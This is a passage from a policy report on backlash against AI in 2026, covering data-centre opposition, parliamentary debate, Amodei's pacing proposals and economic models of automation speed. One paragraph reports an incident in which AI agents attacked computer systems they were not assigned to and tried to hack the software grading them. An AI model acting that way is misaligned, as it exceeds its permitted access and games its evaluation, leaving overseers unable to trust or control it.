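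Wooldridge also argues that AI will produce greater rebellions because it is arriving faster than any earlier economic revolution. His historical example is poor, since he describes the Luddites as workers who had lost their jobs to power looms, when most of the machines they broke were old knitting frames.

Of these explanations, concerns about electricity, water and land have the most direct support, and distrust of companies and officials has some. Fear of future job losses probably contributes, especially to national opinion of AI, but the surveys suggest it was not the main reason people voted against data centres. The best evidence that speed itself matters is that counties acted soon after hearing of a project, but this is also consistent with the other explanations.

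The opposition of 2026 shows that people can organise against a technology and change local policy while nearly everyone who might lose work still has a job. The strikers of 1984 also acted partly on expectations, but they had already seen other pits close. The main grievances in 2026 may not concern work at all, though. People who object to the noise of a data centre might not object when its software replaces accountants, so the case is a poor guide to how people will react if AI does begin to eliminate jobs quickly.

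### What parliaments argued about

National politicians have so far argued more about whether to encourage AI or restrict it than about compensating people who lose work. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and found 5,317 that discussed AI and work. They used a language model to classify the arguments in each speech without telling it the speaker's party, and checked samples against classifications by human coders.

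| Response to AI at work | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Encouraging adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, including benefits and shorter hours | 2.3% |

Political scientists who study automation usually expect job losses to produce demands for compensation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people may have lost out to AI so far to organise such demands. If so, these demands should become more prominent once layoffs rise. The Spanish survey described earlier raises another possibility, that worried workers would rather slow a technology than receive money for its effects.

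The figures don't measure arguments about pace separately. The regulation and restriction category covers moratoria and taxes on robots, but also workers' rights and limits on surveillance. Copyright and protection for the media and creative industries made up the largest part of the category, at 36%. Safeguards against job loss made up 27%, or about 6% of all responses, more than twice the share for compensation.

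Studies have repeatedly found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Yet these parties' speakers, like conservatives, described AI as an opportunity in at least 80% of the speeches that took a clear view. The radical left described it as a threat in about nine out of ten such speeches, and social democrats were about equally split. Radical-right parties could still turn against AI if layoffs grew, but in 2026 most of them were not offering voters a way to oppose it.

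American politicians may have been further from public opinion than politicians in most other countries. The United States was among the countries whose legislators were most inclined to see AI as an opportunity. The data end in April 2026, before the midterm campaign led candidates of both parties to distance themselves from data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium in August.

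### Will the opposition last?

McGuire predicts AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He admits this will sound absurd to most Americans, since AI played no part in the 2024 election and does not appear on Gallup's list of the problems voters consider most important. He expects disruption to jobs, security and privacy to affect voters personally within two years, and doubts that people who lose their livelihoods will care about productivity gains. Wooldridge expects anger at AI to reshape politics even more than the arrival of refugees in rich countries has, and fears some of that anger will turn into terrorism.

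Both forecasts assume that AI will soon do visible harm to many people. McGuire quickly infers job losses from the growth of AI's capabilities, although firms have so far adopted AI much more slowly than it has improved. If that continues, a model many times as capable in 2028 might still have displaced few workers by the election. Goldman Sachs expects the larger effects after 2027, which would leave little time for them to build up before the vote.

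The present opposition could also fade. Voters ranked data centres well below prices and corruption in 2026, and only 10% wanted Washington to make them a priority in 2027, compared with 38% for the economy, according to the TrueDot survey. If bills stopped rising, or if developers paid for their own power and water, many opponents would lose their main reason to object. Local fights may end once a project is cancelled or a town gets used to the building. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, notes that efforts to slow construction before the election were either temporary or "struggled to advance", as Cameron reports.

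Early records don't show restrictions fading. Of the 603 that Miklian counts, 502 remained active and 46 had been extended by October 2026, while 19 had expired and six had been withdrawn. But most were less than a year old, and many had not reached their first expiry date.

Opposition may also change the job losses that the forecasts depend on. Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, writing for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, contrast a scenario of runaway displacement with one in which regulation and public scepticism slow the spread of AI and keep its effect on jobs manageable. In the second scenario, campaigns over water and electricity could spare some workers from losing their jobs quickly, though few campaigners set out to do that.

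## Pacing AI and keeping the support needed to govern it

Town councils that blocked data centres in 2026 may have slowed AI slightly, but few of them were trying to protect jobs. Some economists and AI executives want governments to slow AI deliberately. One argument for doing so is that if AI takes jobs faster than people can find new ones, angry voters could turn against the institutions that regulate it.

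### Why rules on AI need lasting support

A government that regulates AI needs a majority that lasts beyond one election, because companies will keep releasing stronger models for years. It also needs a regulator with enough skilled staff to test those models, and a public willing to accept decisions people dislike, such as blocking a popular product.

Rules without this support can be revoked in a day. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, removing its useful parts along with any bad ones. A law is harder to repeal but also harder to pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but an expert quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026)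 expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks careless advocates of regulation helped cause one such reversal. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the loudest people warning about AI sounded religious and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. In his account, a backlash followed, and by 2025 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, instead blames powerful economic interests and the passage of time without a disaster. Neither offers data, but both describe support for rules falling while the technology was advancing.

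That backlash was against regulation, and it had little to do with lost jobs. Job losses could lead angry voters to demand stricter AI rules, or to elect a party that distrusts experts and closes the regulator. The American tariffs on Chinese goods show how an angry public can get a policy that does little for the people who lost out.

### Slowing development or slowing deployment

Slowing AI *development* means making companies take longer to build more capable models, while slowing *deployment* means making employers take longer to replace workers with AI. Either can happen without the other. If AI companies stopped improving their models tomorrow, employers could still spend years adopting the existing ones, and jobs would keep disappearing. If employers stopped adopting AI, the strongest models would still exist, and criminals could steal them or developers could lose control of them.

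Amodei has argued for slowing both, at different times and for different reasons. In January 2026 he named economic disruption, including job losses, as one of five kinds of risk from AI. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He gives four reasons why workers may not recover as they did after earlier inventions, and the first is speed. The others are the range of mental work AI can do, the way it replaces people according to their ability, and how quickly developers fix its weaknesses.

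Economists often answer such warnings with *Jevons' paradox*, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. If AI makes a lawyer ten times as productive, legal work becomes cheaper, more people buy it, and the number of lawyers may rise (Fortune, 2026). Amodei said in May that economies are good at adapting in this way, but in June his *Policy on the AI Exponential* warned that the pace of AI could overwhelm this kind of adjustment.

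If "disrupt" means eliminate, losing half of these jobs in five years is a decline of 12.9% a year, about three times the natural attrition in the worked example at the start of this report. But entry-level workers move on quickly, so employers could make much of the cut by not hiring. The people who lost out would then mostly be young people who were never hired, like the would-be printers of New York.

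This makes one of Amodei's remedies a poor match for his forecast. In June he proposed tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, which would protect people who already have jobs but not graduates looking for their first. He also proposed wage insurance, which pays the difference in salary when people move to a lower-paid job. This helps people adjust faster but does not slow job losses.

In January Amodei called such measures ways to buy time. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei suggested AI companies could help by steering customers towards new products instead of cutting costs. Mowshowitz doubts that the measures would buy much time. He thinks that if AI became as capable as Amodei expects, only outright protection would save jobs, and he does not much like that idea.

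### The proposals of September and November

In the January essay, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing the technology itself "fundamentally untenable". By September he had changed his mind, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the software that was grading them. He wanted an extra year or two to make models safer before they reached critical levels of capability. He added that society would gain time to decide how to use AI, which is as close as this part of his argument comes to the question of public consent.

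In November, Amodei set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As Stanton describes them, companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A "speed limit" would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and another measure would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

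All five principles concern safety, and none deals with jobs. The table compares them with his proposals from June and with a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and price their services. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, suggested the tax, according to a report by Zhao (2026) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

| Proposal | What it would slow | Main purpose |
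|---|---|---|
| Outside testing, with a power to block models | Training and release | Safety |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Development | Safety |
| Limit on the industry's rate of progress | Development | Safety |
| Tax breaks for avoiding layoffs | Job losses | Jobs |
| Wage insurance | Nothing; it speeds up adjustment | Jobs |
| Token tax | Deployment | Jobs |

Slower development might still protect jobs indirectly, since weaker models can replace fewer people. But in 2026 employers were not using everything existing models could do. Zhao reports that McCrory attributes this to firms having to reorganise their data and working methods first, which is expensive and slow. In July, McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). If slow adoption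 is what limits job losses, pausing the development of better models for a few months would make little difference to workers for some time.

The waiting periods under discussion are also short. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on improving future ones, and that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for everyone. If capabilities double about every four months, as McGuire's sources estimated, 14 days is about a ninth of one doubling and 90 days about three-quarters. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

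Others objected that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is pushing companies towards the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Even a good rule would start with weak public consent if voters thought the leading company had written it.

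### A simulation of people changing jobs

Economists have built models that compare faster and slower automation directly. One of them, *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019), simulates the American labour market as a network of 464 occupations. It uses records of job changes between 2010 and 2017 to estimate how likely a worker leaving one occupation is to move to each of the others.

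In each round of the simulation, employers in each occupation dismiss some workers and open some vacancies. Each unemployed person then applies for one job, usually in an occupation that people with the same background have moved into before. Each vacancy goes to a random applicant, or stays open if no one applies. Automation shifts employers' demand for workers from some occupations to others without changing the total.

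Unemployment still rises substantially for about a decade, because displaced workers are often not qualified for the jobs that are opening. Limits on which jobs workers can move into make unemployment roughly 25% higher than it would be if anyone could take any job. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides have the same estimated chance of being automated, but long-term unemployment rises by 19% among dispatchers and falls by about as much among pharmacy aides, who can move into more of the growing occupations.

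Spreading the same automation over more years reduces how many people are looking for work at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fifth of all workers must change occupation and that automation follows an S-shaped curve, with the middle 80% of it happening over 20, 30 or 40 years. At the peak, automation displaces 1.1% of the workforce a year if the period is 20 years, 0.73% if it is 30 and 0.55% if it is 40. If each person needs six months to find a job, automation adds at most 0.55, 0.37 or 0.27 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

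In this simple sum, the total time people spend out of work is the same at every speed, because each displaced worker loses six months whenever the change comes. The network adds the effect of crowding, where many dispatchers looking for work at once compete for the same few vacancies and each search takes longer. Fast automation therefore increases the total time out of work as well as the peak.

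The model leaves out several things that would make the hardship worse. It lets workers move anywhere in the country for a job, but few of the Americans hit by Chinese imports moved. It also doesn't account for falling wages, and it assumes that new jobs replace all the lost ones.

### Two arguments that markets automate too fast

Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* explains why firms may automate faster than is good for the economy as a whole. In their argument, displaced workers need time to move to a new occupation, and those without savings cannot easily borrow to support themselves in the meantime.

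Suppose a displaced worker can spend £60 a day this year while retraining and expects to spend £90 a day next year. If the value of an extra pound falls in proportion to how much someone already spends, a pound this year is worth as much to this worker as £1.50 next year (90 ÷ 60). To a firm that can borrow at 3%, it is worth only £1.03 next year. Automation costs money at first and pays off later, so the firm invests on terms the worker would reject.

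Beraja and Zorzi find that even a government that does not care about inequality should tax automation to slow it down, because the firm has no reason to take the worker's position into account. The reason for the tax disappears once displaced workers have settled into new occupations, so it supports a delay rather than a permanent limit. It also depends on the government being unable to compensate everyone directly, but they found important gains from slowing automation even where social insurance was generous.

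Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman make a different case for slow adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They consider a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might do serious harm through misuse. Nobody knows at first how dangerous it is, but people learn more as time passes without a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to give it up.

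Waiting is valuable in this situation because it lets people learn before they commit. Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 10 a year but has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would do damage worth 200. If waiting a year would show whether it is dangerous, adopting it now gains 10 but carries an expected loss of 20, so it is better to wait. If the chance of danger were 2%, the expected loss would be only 4, and it would be better to adopt at once.

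Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best path for adopting a new technology usually starts slowly and speeds up as people grow more confident. They also find that where the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because it would do more damage if it went wrong. Firms that do not pay for the damage adopt too fast. A single rule for all industries helps, but generally not enough, since the risk differs between them. A government following this argument might let AI into advertising quickly and into power stations slowly.

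The harm in their model comes from misuse, not unemployment, so the model supports Amodei's safety proposals more than protection for workers. Yet the remedy is slower adoption, which shows that governments can limit deployment for safety as well as to protect workers.

None of the three models includes voters, parties or riots. They measure hardship as lost income, unemployment or damage, so using them to predict backlash requires a further assumption about which kind of hardship provokes it. If people react to peak unemployment, spreading the change over 40 years should reduce backlash a great deal. If they react to permanent losses, the simulation gives less reason to expect a difference, because the same occupations end up smaller at either speed.

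### Safety nets instead of speed limits

Caprettini and Voth, who studied the threshing-machine riots, recommend social safety nets and more alternative jobs rather than government limits on the pace of automation. They make this case in an LSE Business Review article that discusses former New York mayor Bill de Blasio's proposal for a federal commission to decide whether firms could automate. Their reason is that threshing machines led to far fewer riots in parishes close to industrial towns, where labourers could find other work.

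That evidence supports creating other jobs, but it does not count against a speed limit, because the study did not measure how fast machines spread. It also has no comparable evidence that a more generous safety net would have kept labourers calm. Gingrich's comparison of early retirement schemes, described earlier, found no such effect on populist voting.

Governments can also combine a speed limit with a safety net, as West Germany did when it closed its coal mines slowly and pensioned off the miners. For AI, a safety net is easier to design in one respect. To set a speed limit, officials must decide which uses of software replace workers and which help them, while wage insurance only requires a record of what someone earned before and after changing jobs. But wage insurance needs money, and voters must be willing to keep paying for people in other occupations.

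### What delay costs

Slowing the adoption of a technology reduces the income of everyone who would have gained from it. If AI eventually raised national income by 10%, in equal yearly steps, then ignoring growth and interest, a 20-year rollout would add three times today's annual national income over the next 40 years, while a 40-year rollout would add two times. The slower rollout would therefore cost a full year's national income. A government could compensate many displaced workers with part of that money, which is the strongest economic reason to prefer a safety net over slowing AI down. But the government has to collect the money and pay it out, and Americans who lost factory jobs to China received little of what other Americans saved from that trade.

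When medical progress is delayed, people die who could have been saved. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He therefore wants faster approval of new drugs, along with slower development of the models that may help find them. Limiting the replacement of office workers would put fewer medical benefits at risk than limiting AI development, because hospitals could still use the newest models to look for treatments.

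### Rivals who do not slow down

A slowdown by one company or country may achieve little if others carry on. Amodei concedes this about companies in a passage Stanton quotes, writing that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. His answer is a law that binds every American developer. For China he proposes export controls on chips, a block on Chinese use of foreign data centres, better protection for models, and a crackdown on *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's answers. In September he also proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, but admitted that their compliance would be hard to check. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world gave that call a mixed response.

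Whether this would work depends on how far ahead American companies are and how well the controls hold. If China is a year behind, American developers can slow down by several months without losing their lead, but not by several years. Rivalry with China is a weaker argument against slowing deployment. American hospitals and law firms would be unlikely to lose patients and clients to Chinese ones if they took longer to replace their staff. Software companies and call centres do face foreign competitors, so limiting deployment there could eliminate the jobs it was meant to protect.

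### Backlash that improves the rules

Backlash can also produce reform. The riots of 1830, for example, may have helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832. A government that kept the public calm by slowing AI might lose the pressure it needs to pass any rules. Amodei partly agrees, writing that public concern about AI is democratic accountability working as it should, and that it has made policymakers unusually open to action. He worries only that this concern could turn into "formless anger and violence".

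The aftermath of the 2026 elections gives this argument some support. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had shown they were unhappy about AI and that Democrats seemed to be taking this seriously. She thought some Republicans might now cooperate too. But the voters who rejected data centres mostly complained about electricity and water. The surveys only partly support Amodei's view that hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic worries. A politician could respond to that hostility by moving the data centres elsewhere, which would not address job losses or safety.

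Pacing may also do little about conflict that begins before AI has displaced many people. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the largest disruptions may come from the expectation of advanced AI as well as from AI itself, because people act on what they think is coming. He supports this with historical analogies but does not test it. If he is right, a government that slowed AI while warning of its dangers could calm some people and alarm others.

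### When friction does the slowing

AI may spread slowly even if no government decides that it should. In the more hopeful of Dabla-Norris and Korinek's two scenarios for the Peterson Institute, it does, and regulation and public scepticism keep the effect on jobs manageable. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, outlined three scenarios in February. In the first, which is similar, firms adopt AI widely but gradually enough to avoid mass unemployment, as Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) reports.

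In this scenario, mild opposition slows AI, and the slower pace prevents a more serious backlash. In the usual argument for pacing, the government slows AI before people turn against it. The scenario is plausible because AI already faces so much friction, both from firms' disorganised data and in local councils. However, it is only a scenario, with no estimate of how likely the friction is to last.

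Friction is also a poor substitute for a plan. Opponents can stop a data centre because they can see it, but they can't stop an accountancy firm from buying software that runs in a data centre elsewhere. Friction gives workers more time but no money or training, whereas the New York printers' agreement promised printers jobs until they retired. In his speech (Federal Reserve, 2026), Barr said the effect on workers would depend on how society handled the transition, as well as on the size of the disruption and how long the benefits took to arrive.

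### Is the China shock a good guide?

People who fear a rapid loss of jobs to AI often point to Chinese imports, which did lasting damage that most economists had not expected. *AI versus the China Shock*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues that the comparison is misleading because AI threatens different people in different places than Chinese imports did.

The study compared the 5% of American workers most exposed to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007, about 6 million people, with the workers whose tasks AI could speed up most. Most of the first group had no education beyond high school. In the broadest AI-exposed group, made up of workers AI could help with at least half of their tasks, most have a bachelor's degree or higher, and 43% are in the top third of earners, compared with about a third of the workers exposed to Chinese imports.

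According to EIG, competition from Chinese imports cost low-paid workers in the most exposed industries about 1.2 years' pay over 16 years, while middle earners lost much less and the highest-paid third lost almost nothing. The imports also hit a few places very hard. The ten most exposed commuting zones had 5.8 times the average exposure, whereas the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. Towns recover more easily from losing a few jobs than from losing their main employer.

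These differences are real, but some could have the opposite effect. A factory manager who lost his job in 2003 could find another employer because most industries that hired educated people were growing. AI could shrink many of those industries at the same time. In the occupational network, a worker's prospects depend on whether neighboring jobs are also disappearing, and the evidence from the China shock can't show what happens to educated workers when they are. If AI affects every region equally, workers can't escape by moving either.

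The political effect could differ too. The China shock changed votes in particular districts, which both parties' leaders ignored for years. Educated people vote more often than others and live in every state, so politicians might respond sooner. Nobody has tested whether educated voters would also turn to radical parties.

The think tank's reassuring case is weakest on speed, as its researchers partly accept. They consider whether AI's effects could be faster and more severe than those of Chinese imports, but think it unlikely because data centres take time to build and central banks can respond better to a national slump than to a local one. Carnegie Endowment researchers note that forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ sharply because they depend on how fast capabilities improve, how fast firms adopt them and how well people adapt.

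A rough calculation shows how much the pace could matter. By EIG's broadest measure, about 27% of American workers, or roughly 43 million people, are exposed to AI. Employers already end about 30 million jobs a year through layoffs and closures, and most of the people affected find new ones. If all 43 million exposed jobs disappeared over ten years, which is far more than most economists expect, annual job losses would rise by 4.3 million, or about 14%. If they disappeared over three years, annual losses would rise by 14.3 million, or almost half. EIG's researchers concede that if AI upended the labour market overnight, comparing it with the China shock or any other past shock would be pointless.
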